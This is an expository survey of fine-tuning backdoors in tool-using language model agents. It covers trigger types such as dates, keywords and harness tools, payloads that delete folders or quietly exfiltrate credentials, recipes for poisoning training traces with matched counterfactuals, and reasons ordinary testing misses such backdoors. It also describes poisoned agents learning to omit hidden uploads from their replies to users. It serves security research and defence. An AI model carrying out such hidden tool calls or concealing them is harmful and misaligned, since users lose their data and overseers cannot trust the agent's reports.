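# Fine-tuning backdoors in tool-using language model agents, and whether later training removes them

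## Tool-using agents, fine-tuning and backdoors

A fine-tuning backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the model's input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. A backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, but in a language model agent, where a model picks actions and other software performs them, it can delete a folder or send a customer's address to a stranger's server. Anyone who can tamper with the training data or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) can try to plant a backdoor. Many developers start from weights they did not train and then train the model further for their own purposes, so their risk depends largely on whether this later training removes the backdoor.

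### One turn of an agent

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Drawing one token after another produces text, but text alone cannot open a file or send an email. *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A second program, the harness, shows the model its tools, executes the calls the model produces and returns the results.

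*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks why a test is failing. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of every available tool and its arguments, any earlier conversation and the new request. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. In this example, it might call a function that reads files and give the name of the test file. The harness parses the call, reads the file and appends the contents to the prompt. The model then uses the longer prompt to produce its next output, which might be a call that edits the file. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

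Everything a tool returns stays in the prompt until the harness condenses a long conversation. A web page or file written by a stranger therefore sits in the same context as the user's request and can affect every later call.

The harness mostly checks a call's form. If the function exists and the arguments fit its declared format, the call can run, whether it lists a directory or deletes it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, that the call runs with the harness's privileges, "often the same as the user's". Someone who got the same command from a chatbot would have to paste it into a terminal to run it, a step the agent removes.

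Harnesses such as Codex set some limits on what an agent can do. Codex restricts what its own shell tool can reach and can ask the user before running a command, but Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. The agent's closing message is a poor check on what the agent did during the turn, because the same model writes it. A user may read that the test now passes and never learn what else the agent ran.

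### What fine-tuning does

Developers turn a general model into a competent agent by training it further, often on traces (recorded sequences of an agent's observations and actions). Anthropic, for instance, has optimised Claude on thousands of successful traces that use the company's published tool formats.

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum over pairs of a context $x$ and a response $y$. With $\theta$ for the weights, it reads:

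$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\theta}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that each token of the example response becomes more probable, given the context and the response tokens before it.

Syros and colleagues explain that the training loss for an agent's trace conventionally counts only the assistant's turns. The model conditions its predictions on the system prompt, tool descriptions, user messages and tool results, but it is not trained to predict them. In an invented trace from a shop's support agent, a customer asks to cancel an order, the model calls a look-up function, the harness returns the status "shipped", and the model writes that it is too late to cancel. Training on this trace makes the look-up call more probable after such a request, and the refusal more probable after such a status. It does not train the model to predict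 the word "shipped". If a second trace has the status "pending" followed by a cancellation call, training on both teaches the model a rule that depends on one word in the context. A backdoor is the same kind of rule, except that an attacker chose the condition and the tool call, and the training objective does not distinguish it from a legitimate rule.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which comes up repeatedly in work on backdoors, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can share this file, called an adapter, by itself or merge it into the base weights.

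Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains a model on prompts that are each paired with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a frozen reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate model to score responses, and the model doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

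Reinforcement learning works without example responses. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, according to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), became popular for its efficiency and through the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the group doesn't favour any attempt over another.

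### From image classifiers to language models

Backdoors in neural networks predate language model agents. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) played a dishonest firm hired to train an image classifier for a customer who checks the result on private test images. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data that included altered images with false labels. Its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it gave the attackers' chosen label to more than 99% of images with a small bright mark in the corner. A street-sign detector built the same way classified over 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

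They also retrained the last layers of a backdoored sign-recognition network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting downloader might, and this weakened the backdoor without removing it. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary images but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. For a network retrained from one without a backdoor, the drop was much smaller, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Later the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knew nothing about the model, couldn't see the other training data, and could only add a few samples. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 raised the attack success rate above 90%. One trigger was a pair of reading glasses, which made the system identify different wearers as the same person,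 chosen by the attacker.

Researchers next studied backdoors in language models. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) put a backdoor triggered by a rare keyword into BERT, a model that users download and fine-tune for tasks such as classifying spam or film reviews. The backdoor had to survive the victim's own fine-tuning. When the attacker knew the victim's dataset, the keyword made the classifier label every negative test review as positive, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the clean model's 92.9%. When the attacker had only a stand-in dataset, whether the backdoor survived depended on how the attacker had inserted it. In one case, simple poisoning worked on only 14.5% of negative reviews, while a training method designed to withstand later fine-tuning worked on 99.8%.

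By 2024, backdoor attacks were targeting models that generate text. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that could persist through several kinds of safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Attacks such as BadAgent make the model produce a harmful tool call instead of harmful text.

### Who supplies the model and the data

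Gu and colleagues call the route by which users find, download and retrain other people's models the model supply chain. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in building an agent. A developer picks a base model, often from a public repository, gathers traces, and fine-tunes the model on them. The resulting checkpoint, a saved set of weights, may go back to a repository and become someone else's base model.

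Each party along this chain sees only a part of it.

| Party | Provides | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of base weights | The starting model | Its own training data and methods | Later users' data and harnesses |
| Supplier of traces | Recorded observations and actions | Its own traces and the public tool formats | The developer's weights and training run |
| Operator of a website or tool | Text that enters traces during collection | Its own pages or tool outputs | The finished dataset and the model |
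| Developer who fine-tunes | A checkpoint or an adapter | All the traces, and the weights as numbers | The base model's full history and the suppliers' motives |
| User | Tasks, a harness and permissions | Prompts, tool calls and results | The training data behind the model |

A website operator may be able to poison an agent's training data without having access to it, because many developers no longer pay people to demonstrate tasks. Instead, they have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. A hostile page can contain instructions that lead the teacher into a harmful action, and the recording of that action may end up in the training set.

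Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers by what they can access: the training data, the weights, adapters on sharing platforms, or a hosted fine-tuning service where they can only upload examples. The research they survey most often assumes that the attacker tampers with the training data.

An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint gives up control of it, and Syros and colleagues stress that the attacker can choose neither the victim nor the harness the model will run in. But attackers can easily study harnesses in advance, even proprietary ones, because anyone who connects a local model to a harness can observe every prompt it sends.

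The buyer has a harder task, because nobody can read weights as one reads source code, and Syros and colleagues know of no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. Traces can at least be read, but there are a great many of them. One web-browsing dataset that Boisvert and colleagues used holds 45,000 observation-action pairs. An action that sends data to a server may also look harmful only to a reader who knows what the user asked for.

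### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoored agent mainly by three rates, and an invented example shows how they differ. A researcher who knows the trigger tests a support agent on 300 tasks. In 200 of them the trigger is absent. The agent completes 130 of these correctly, which is a task success rate of 65%, and in one it makes the attacker's chosen tool call, the payload, for no reason: a false-trigger rate of 0.5%. The remaining 100 tasks contain the trigger. The model produces the payload in 93 of them, the harness rejects three of these calls as malformed, and 90 take effect. The attack success rate is 90%. (Syros and colleagues report the equivalent of the 93% separately, as an emit rate, because a model can attempt a payload and get it wrong.)

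Suppose a developer who doesn't know about the trigger has only the 200 ordinary tasks, and uses them to compare this agent with one trained from the same base model on clean data. The clean agent completes 128 tasks (64%), so if the results led the developer to prefer either agent, it would be the backdoored one.

A larger test of the same sort would not help, because two models that behave identically on every input without the trigger must get the same score on every test without it, however they behave when it appears. Ten thousand ordinary tasks would measure the 65% more precisely but give no information about the 90%. The developer might find the trigger by luck, but an attacker has good reason to choose one that ordinary tests do not contain.

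Ordinary testing can expose a backdoor through a false trigger, where the agent produces the payload without the trigger being present. If this happens in 0.5% of tasks, a test of 200 independent tasks has about a 63% chance of producing at least one stray payload. Syros and colleagues measured a rate of zero in eleven of their twelve main conditions, and at that rate the test would produce none. A stray payload is also easy to miss if the test scores only whether the task succeeded.

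Gu and colleagues concluded in 2017 that validation on clean images was not sufficient to detect their attack. Boisvert and colleagues found the same with agents that browse the web and call tools. After direct poisoning of the traces, the agents' task success matched that of models fine-tuned on clean data. Poisoning can also lower performance visibly. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, the smaller of two coding models dropped from 31.0% to 24.1% on a benchmark of command-line tasks after supervised fine-tuning on poisoned traces. A developer who noticed the drop would still have had little reason to suspect a backdoor, since fine-tuning on clean data also lowered small coding models' scores by roughly five points in work that Syros and colleagues cite.

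## What a conditional tool-call backdoor is

Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoored agent as a policy with two branches. A policy $\pi$ takes an observation $o$, meaning everything in the model's context at that step, and assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next. With $\theta'$ for the weights after the attack and $t$ for the trigger, the definition reads:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

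The ordinary policy $\pi^{\star}$ carries out the user's task, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ does what the attacker wants. Both have the subscript $\theta'$ because the same weights produce both. The model contains no line of code that checks for $t$, so the equation describes only how the model behaves.

Syros and colleagues define a backdoor by how the attacker changes the training data. A trigger map $\tau$ inserts the trigger into an input $x$, a payload map $p$ rewrites the correct output $y$ into the attacker's tool call, and a poison rate $\rho$ sets how many examples are poisoned. They calculate $\rho$ relative to the clean traces alone and add an unpoisoned counterpart for every poisoned trace, so a poison rate of 50% means that a quarter of all training traces carry the payload.

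### Three requirements

Write $f_{\theta}$ for a model's output and $\theta_0$ for the weights before the attack. A successful backdoor then has to satisfy:

$$f_{\theta'}(\tau(x)) = p(y), \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) \neq p(y), \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

A backdoored agent produces the payload when the trigger is present (measured by attack success rate), doesn't produce it otherwise (false-trigger rate), and does ordinary tasks as well as it did before (task success rate).

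A model can carry out the attack reliably but fail the requirement to still do ordinary tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) reports six training configurations, all with high learning rates, that reached 100% attack success. With these configurations, the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell to between 0% and 8%, too low for anyone to keep using it for long. The untouched model's success rate was 50% to 69%, depending on the set of tasks.

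A backdoored agent can also produce the payload when the trigger is absent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2% limit.

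Whether a poisoned model keeps its ordinary ability depends on the comparison. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, Pallakonda and colleagues' smaller poisoned models scored about 6 points below the base model, while the larger ones matched it. The larger ones lost 6 to 8 points on one tool-use benchmark, but a model fine-tuned on only the benign examples had similar losses, so the researchers attributed the decline to fine-tuning in general.

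The definition also sets no minimum for how often the payload must appear. Pallakonda and colleagues count a backdoor as installed at 90% attack success. Huang and colleagues, who study removal, count one as persisting if its payload still appears in more than 15% of triggered trials, so a backdoor that works 40% of the time would meet their threshold for persisting without meeting Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold for being installed.

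A model can detect a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to write a fixed phrase when they detected the trigger, so that detection could be measured separately from the harmful action. Some later training removed the harmful action but not the phrase. The resulting model still detects the trigger, but it has no backdoor under the two-branch definition because it acts normally with or without the trigger.

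### Where a trigger enters and what form it takes

A trigger can appear in any part of the context, and its position largely determines who sets it off. If it is in the user's request, the user sets it off, usually without knowing. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a particular language or a formal, bureaucratic style as the trigger.

A trigger in a tool result or web page lets the attacker choose when the backdoor activates. Syros and colleagues put a keyword into file names and file contents in five open-source code repositories. The agent encountered the keyword during harmless tasks, such as listing the files or summarising the introductory text. On a web page, the trigger can be in elements that the agent reads but human visitors never see.

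Harnesses also fill in fields of the system prompt, such as the user's location or the date. Huang and colleagues used a city name and a block of network addresses as triggers. A date trigger needs no action from the attacker after release and can activate every copy of the model at about the same time. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that sanitising inputs cannot remove such a trigger unless the defender already knows what it is.

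Triggers also differ in form. A rare string, like Syros and colleagues' keyword, almost never appears by accident, so it causes few false triggers, but the attacker has to get it into the agent's input. An ordinary string, such as a city name, comes up in normal use without the attacker's help, and attackers can plant such triggers as early as pretraining. A trigger can also be a language or a writing style, which a filter can't detect by looking for a single word.

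Some triggers depend on meaning. Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier work by Price and colleagues in which the trigger was news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, so the model had to recognise events as unfamiliar. The date trigger that Pallakonda and colleagues used may be simpler. All their poisoned examples carried the same year and all the benign ones an earlier year, so the model could have learned to look for that year's four digits without learning to compare dates.

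A trigger doesn't have to be text. In MetaBackdoor, an attack described by Syros and colleagues, the trigger is the length of the input. The notation $t \in o$ doesn't cover this case, so it is safer to read the condition as any property of the context that the model can detect.

Huang and colleagues found that the type of trigger had little effect on whether they could install a backdoor. With a suitable learning rate, they could pair any of nine triggers (cities, network addresses, languages and a style) with any of seven harmful actions and reach roughly 100% attack success with no false triggers.

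### Queries, observations and thoughts

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, classified attacks by which parts of a trace the attacker changes. Their agents write a short piece of reasoning before each action. Let $q$ be the user's query, $ta_i$ the thought and action at step $i$, and $ta_N$ the final answer. The environment returns an observation after each action. With hats on the parts that the attacker alters, the poisoned traces are:

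$$\begin{aligned}
\text{query attack:} \quad & (\hat{q},\ ta_1, \dots, ta_j,\ \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N) \\
\text{observation attack:} \quad & (q,\ ta_1, \dots, ta_j,\ \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N), \quad j \geq 1 \\
\text{thought attack:} \quad & (q,\ \widehat{ta}_1, \dots, \widehat{ta}_{N-1},\ ta_N)
\end{aligned}$$

In a query attack, the trigger is in the request, so the agent can misbehave from its first step ($j = 0$). In an observation attack, the trigger is in something the environment returns, and the agent behaves normally until then. A thought attack changes the intermediate steps but leaves the final answer correct.

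They tested the query and observation attacks on a shopping agent built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search for and buy only one brand. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally but bought that brand whenever it appeared in the results. With 50 poisoned traces, which made up 2.6% of all training traces and 12.5% of the shopping ones, the query attack succeeded on 100% of test requests and the observation attack on 78%. Agents trained without poisoned traces also behaved as the observation attack intended in 7% to 9% of tests, so the backdoor accounts for slightly less than 78%.

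Yang and colleagues concluded that responding to a trigger is harder for agents when it appears in an observation. That may be true with small amounts of poisoned data, but Syros and colleagues, using far more poisoned data and newer models, reached 97.0% with triggers that arrived only through tool results.

The thought attack trained an agent to prefer one of three translation tools. The agent still translated correctly and performed similarly to a clean agent on other tasks. A single call to the favoured tool would be enough for the tool's operator to read whatever the user sent to it.

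The thought attack differs from the others in its payload, so it fits poorly in a list of trigger positions. It still needs a trigger, which in this experiment was a request for translation. It also resembles ordinary product design, because a developer might have good reasons to train an agent to prefer a translation tool. The traces could look the same in both cases, and only the purpose of the person who made them would distinguish a backdoor from a default setting.

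### Payloads that end the task and payloads that run beside it

Syros and colleagues divide payloads by their effect on the task in progress. A truncating payload ends the task; their example does this by deleting the agent's working folder. An interleaving payload runs alongside the task, which continues normally. They built one that leaks every command run on the machine and another that lets the attacker connect to the machine. Attack success did not differ consistently between the two types.

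The difference matters to the victim, who will notice a missing folder but may never notice an extra call. In Pallakonda and colleagues' main models, 95% to 97% of the malicious calls accompanied the call the user needed. When the models ran without random sampling, no reply mentioned the upload. The base model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of replies, so the poisoned models had learned to leave it out. The attackers had inserted a call into ordinary conversations without changing the original replies, and the models learned to reproduce those replies without any reward for hiding the upload.

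Yang and colleagues' shopping agent fits neither type. It finishes the task but chooses what the attacker wants, and it makes no extra call, so a monitor looking for unexpected calls would find nothing.

### Back-Reveal: theft that resembles a search

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal from two common tool calls. The attacker publishes a model specialised for some group, such as livestreamers or people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. When the trigger appears, the agent reads the user's stored details from its memory tool, then sends a web request that looks like a documentation search but has those details encoded in the address. The request goes to the attacker's server, which returns a relevant answer.

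The trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from the group's field, all of which must appear somewhere in the request. Zhang and Pei call this a semantic trigger, although by their own rule it depends on particular words. They generated 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger, mixed in matched clean ones, and fully fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

They tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones. The attack succeeded on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered queries, slightly more often with longer triggers. The backdoor wrongly activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of general queries when the trigger was one word, and on at most 0.3% when it was two or more. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 0.9%. The false-trigger test was fairly easy, because general questions rarely contain a field's technical terms. A harder test would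 use livestreamers' questions that lacked just one of the required words.

The server's answers can also draw out more information. An answer that openly tells the agent to ask for the user's location tends to rank low when the harness sorts search results by relevance, and only 66.1% of such answers made the top five. Zhang and Pei trained a second model to rewrite the instruction as a factual remark, for example that network performance varies by region, and 88.6% of those answers made the top five. Two commercial-style filters placed after the ranking step reduced this only to 86.7% and 81.2%. Neither filter could have stopped the theft, because both inspect search results and the stolen data leaves in the request.

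Zhang and Pei calculated how much a longer conversation would leak but did not measure it with real users. If the user answers every follow-up question, the calculated leak is about 7.8 of 10 personal details after five turns. If each turn has only a 50% chance that the user answers and the trigger stays in context, the figure is about 2.6. The calculation also assumes that the server includes the user's trigger words in its tool results, so the backdoor activates again even if the user never repeats them.

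### When the harness is part of the trigger

Syros and colleagues also built a backdoor that activated only when their keyword appeared in the context and the harness offered a tool found only in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With both present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in their 4-billion-parameter model and 95.0% in the 9-billion-parameter one. When they removed the tool but kept the keyword, the success rate fell to 0% in both models. It was also 0% under Pi, an open-source harness.

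The tool in question served to identify the harness. All the payloads in the study are shell commands, which don't use that tool, so the agent's inability to call it doesn't explain the zeros. The two-branch definition still covers this case if $o$ includes the list of tools and $t$ stands for the whole combination. A tester who knew the keyword but tried it in a different harness would measure 0% and might wrongly clear the model.

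The larger model was less precise. When the keyword was absent, it produced the payload in 5.0% of trials with the tool, 1.0% without the tool and 2.0% under Pi.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how well a backdoor that was not bound to a harness carried over to others. They wrote the poisoned traces in Claude Code's format, at a poison rate of 50% of the clean traces, and did not adapt the models to the other harnesses.

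| Harness | Attack success, 4B model | Attack success, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's shell tool resembles Claude Code's, while Codex expects a shell command in a different structure. Syros and colleagues think this probably explains the larger drop. When the models attempted the payload, they nearly always reproduced it accurately, so changing the harness mostly affected whether they attempted it.

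These averages cover only five repositories, and results varied widely between them. Under Codex, the smaller model's attack success ranged from 0% in one repository to 90% in another. Under Pi it was 85% or more in four repositories and 0% in the fifth. An attack success rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness on particular tasks, and a low rate in one setting is only weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

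### What is not a fine-tuning backdoor

Several other attacks make an agent misbehave under particular conditions. They differ mainly in where the link between the condition and the harm is stored.

| Problem | Where the connection is stored | Can it outlast a change of model? | Can it outlast clearing the agent's memory and documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning backdoor | The weights | No | Yes |
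| Prompt injection | Text the agent is reading | Yes, if the new model also obeys the text | Yes, if the agent reads the text again |
| Poisoned memory or retrieval | Saved notes or a document collection | Yes, if the new model uses them | No |
| General misalignment | The weights, with no specific condition | No | Yes |

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in a page or file, so the text has to convey what the attacker wants. A backdoor's trigger can be an unrelated city name, because the model learned in training to delete files when it sees that name. Boisvert and colleagues show that an injection can turn into a backdoor if the model that collects training traces follows it.

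Poisoned memory is more like a backdoor, since it can also lie dormant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make assistants save a false fact about the user, for example that the user wants every exported file sent to a certain address. The attack works only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it in a later conversation and then acts on it. GPT-5.5 saved the false notes in up to 99.8% of attempts. Once a note had been retrieved, assistants took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations across models. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the note ends it.

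Researchers don't use the word "backdoor" consistently. *AgentPoison* (Chen et al., 2024) uses it for an attack that puts poisoned entries into an agent's long-term memory or the documents it searches. With fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average and reduced ordinary performance by at most 1%. Judged by its behaviour, the whole agent meets all three requirements, and it falls outside the definition only because the subscript $\theta'$ places the behaviour in the model's weights. *BadAgent* (2024) fits the definition because the attackers fine-tune the model on poisoned data, then show it the trigger in its input or environment.

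A generally misaligned model behaves badly across many situations, so a broad set of tests has a fair chance of exposing it. But Pallakonda and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks could not distinguish their poisoned models from models trained on benign data. The difference between general misalignment and a conditional backdoor is still a matter of degree. Most of their models trained on more poisoned than benign examples also misbehaved without the trigger, and if a model misbehaved on every prompt, its behavior would no longer be conditional.

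### Persistence within a run and persistence through training

"Persistence" also has two meanings in this literature. For a developer who fine-tunes downloaded weights, it means that the link between trigger and payload survives further training. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the effect of tampering carries over from one step to the next within a single run. They divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, tamper with the output of one stage, and track what changes in later steps. For example, a false document retrieved at step two might distort the plan at step three and the action at step four.

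For GPT models, the paper reports this persistence as 43.58% when the tampering targeted planning, 77.97% when it targeted memory and 60.28% when it targeted tool use. Its results also list these figures as attack success rates, averaged over attacks and tasks. They therefore measure how often the attacker got the intended behaviour, and don't separately show how far a trigger's effect persisted.

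No one retrains a model between the tampering and the measurement. Feng and colleagues ran many of these attacks on closed models such as GPT and Claude by interfering with the plans, memories and tool results around the model. A high figure suggests that an agent readily reuses corrupted intermediate results. The figure would be the same whether or not fine-tuning could remove a backdoor from the weights.

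## How poisoned fine-tuning data implants the tool call

A fine-tuning backdoor begins with training traces in which a condition and a tool call repeatedly appear together. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces teaches the model to make the call when the condition is present, just as it taught the shop's support agent when to cancel an order.

### From imitation to a conditional rule

Suppose that in a few of the support agent's traces, the look-up result contains the trigger, and the model's next turn includes an extra call that sends the customer's details elsewhere. In the rest, the result has no trigger and the model only answers the customer. Fine-tuning makes the extra call more probable after results with the trigger. After other results, it makes the plain answer more probable and the extra call less probable, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one.

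A little algebra shows why the model ends up relying on the trigger. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model starts the payload when the trigger is present, and $p_0$ the probability that it does so when the trigger is absent. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the part of the training loss that depends on this choice is:

$$L = -\,n_p \log p_1 \;-\; n_c \log (1 - p_0)$$

A model that ignores the trigger gives the payload the same probability with the trigger ($p_1$) as without it ($p_0$). If examples with and without the trigger are equally common, its loss is lowest when both probabilities are one half, at $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ per pair of examples. A model that uses the trigger can bring the loss close to zero by moving $p_1$ towards one and $p_0$ towards zero. Training therefore favours the feature of the context that best predicts the continuation, and the attacker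 has arranged for that feature to be the trigger.

The payload is usually a fixed string, so the first few tokens of the call largely determine the rest. Results from Syros and colleagues are consistent with this. In eleven of their twelve main conditions, every payload the models attempted in unfamiliar repositories matched the intended one exactly. The exception was the smaller model at the lower poison rate, which attempted one payload in 41.3% of trials and carried it out in 32.7%.

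### Why the examples without the trigger matter

The trigger may not be the only feature that predicts the payload. Suppose all the poisoned traces concern refunds and none of the clean ones do. The model can then reach the same low loss by sending out data whenever a customer asks for a refund. It would pass any test the attacker ran with the trigger present, but it would also leak data during ordinary refund requests, where a developer could notice.

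A matched example prevents this shortcut. It is a copy of the poisoned trace with the trigger and payload removed and the normal continuation left in place. If every poisoned refund trace has a matched example, refunds occur equally often with and without the payload, so they no longer predict it. The same is true of anything else the two copies share, such as the length of the tool result or the customer's tone.

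Syros and colleagues call the unpoisoned copy of each poisoned example a counterfactual. They computed the loss in both copies only after the point where the trigger appears or would have appeared, so the pair trains the model on exactly the choice the trigger is supposed to control. For the backdoor that needed both a keyword and a particular tool, they also included examples with only one of the two, again with normal continuations. They hypothesize that counterfactuals help, but did not train a comparison model without them.

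*SilentCall* comes closest to testing this. Most of its backdoored models misfired without the trigger once the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, which is good evidence that untriggered examples keep the behaviour conditional. But Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of benign examples, not how closely they resembled the poisoned ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much that resemblance helps.

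### BadAgent

*BadAgent* (2024) is the usual starting point for attacks of this kind on tool-using agents, and it says it may be the first. Li and colleagues call it one of the earliest. Yang and colleagues had posted their study of backdoored agents about four months before *BadAgent*.

The experiments covered three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and three tasks. An operating-system agent learned to download and run a malicious program when the user's request contained the trigger. A web-navigation agent learned to click a hidden button on a page, and a shopping agent learned to buy a particular product when it appeared in the shop. The researchers trained each combination of model and task with two variants of low-rank adaptation, AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which gave 18 attacked agents.

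Attack success was at least 85% in all 18 cases, and none of the agents produced the payload on clean test inputs. Before poisoning, the same models never produced it, even with the trigger present. These results are strong, but the tests were small. The operating-system success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases, and an agent with a false-trigger rate of several per cent could still produce no payloads in 20 cases.

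The amount of poisoned data is less clear. The text gives 50% of the training data, but a later table, which compares different amounts for the model ChatGLM3, labels the same results 100%. The difference affects the explanation of how the agents learned when to leave the payload out. If half the traces were clean, the agents could have learned this from them. If all the traces were poisoned, the agents must have relied on the ordinary steps inside those traces, or on what they had learned before. The paper also states that its training data mixed poisoned and clean examples, which favours the 50% figure, but then it is unclear what the table's lower settings of 60% and 20% are percentages of.

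Whatever the denominator, the lowest setting shows how much the training method can matter. With QLoRA, attack success stayed at 100% on all three tasks. With AdaLoRA and the same share of poisoned data, it was 91.2% for web navigation, 86.1% for shopping and only 35% for the operating-system agent. (*BadAgent* also tested later fine-tuning on clean data, which barely weakened the backdoors.)

### A date as the trigger

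In *Sleeper Cell*, the March predecessor of *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) included matched pairs in their dataset from the start. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 requests for routine developer tasks and expand each into a conversation with a slot for one additional tool call. Each conversation has a benign and a poisoned copy, which differ only in the slot and the date in the system prompt. The benign copy has an empty slot and a date from 2015 to 2025. The poisoned copy has a date after 2025, and its slot holds a fixed call that sends the attacker the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep credentials.

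After supervised fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 98.1% of triggered trials and 0.9% of untriggered ones. Both figures are averages over 21 settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The share of ordinary terminal requests that the model handled correctly also rose from 44.7% to 86.2%, so the poisoned model would have looked like a clear improvement to someone who needed a terminal agent.

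The paper then adds a reinforcement learning stage, partly on the grounds that a model with supervised fine-tuning alone tends to behave maliciously whatever the date. Its own false-trigger rate of 0.9% hardly supports that claim. In *SilentCall*, the same team repeated the supervised stage with about 9,000 conversations and two model sizes. Without random sampling, the models reached attack success rates of 99.6% and 99.7%, with false-trigger rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, and the researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning was enough. Control models trained only on the benign copies never produced the payload across 1,000 triggered prompts, which rules out the base model and the training recipe as its source.

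### How many poisoned examples it takes

Published figures for the required amount of poisoned data differ by more than a factor of ten, and some of them look contradictory.

| Agent and test | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, trigger in the request (Yang and colleagues) | 5 / 20 / 40 | about 1,900 | 37% / 73% / 100% |
| Retail support (Boisvert and colleagues) | 40 / 80 / 100 | about 4,000 | 0% / 1.02% / 97.13% |
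| Web browsing (Boisvert and colleagues) | 225 / 454 | about 45,000 | just above 0% / 99.1% |
| Terminal commands (Pallakonda and colleagues) | fewer than 750 | 795 to 3,181 | below 90% in every run |
| Coding, familiar tasks (Syros and colleagues) | about 600 | about 3,000 | 85.9% to 100% |
| Coding, unfamiliar repositories (Syros and colleagues) | about 600 | about 3,000 | 32.7% to 63.4% |
| Coding, unfamiliar repositories (Syros and colleagues) | about 1,200 | about 3,600 | 84.1% to 94.8% |

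The poison rates in the last three rows are 25% and 50% of about 2,400 clean traces, and the clean examples in those rows include the counterfactuals. The units also vary, since a web-browsing example is a single observation and action, while most of the others are whole traces.

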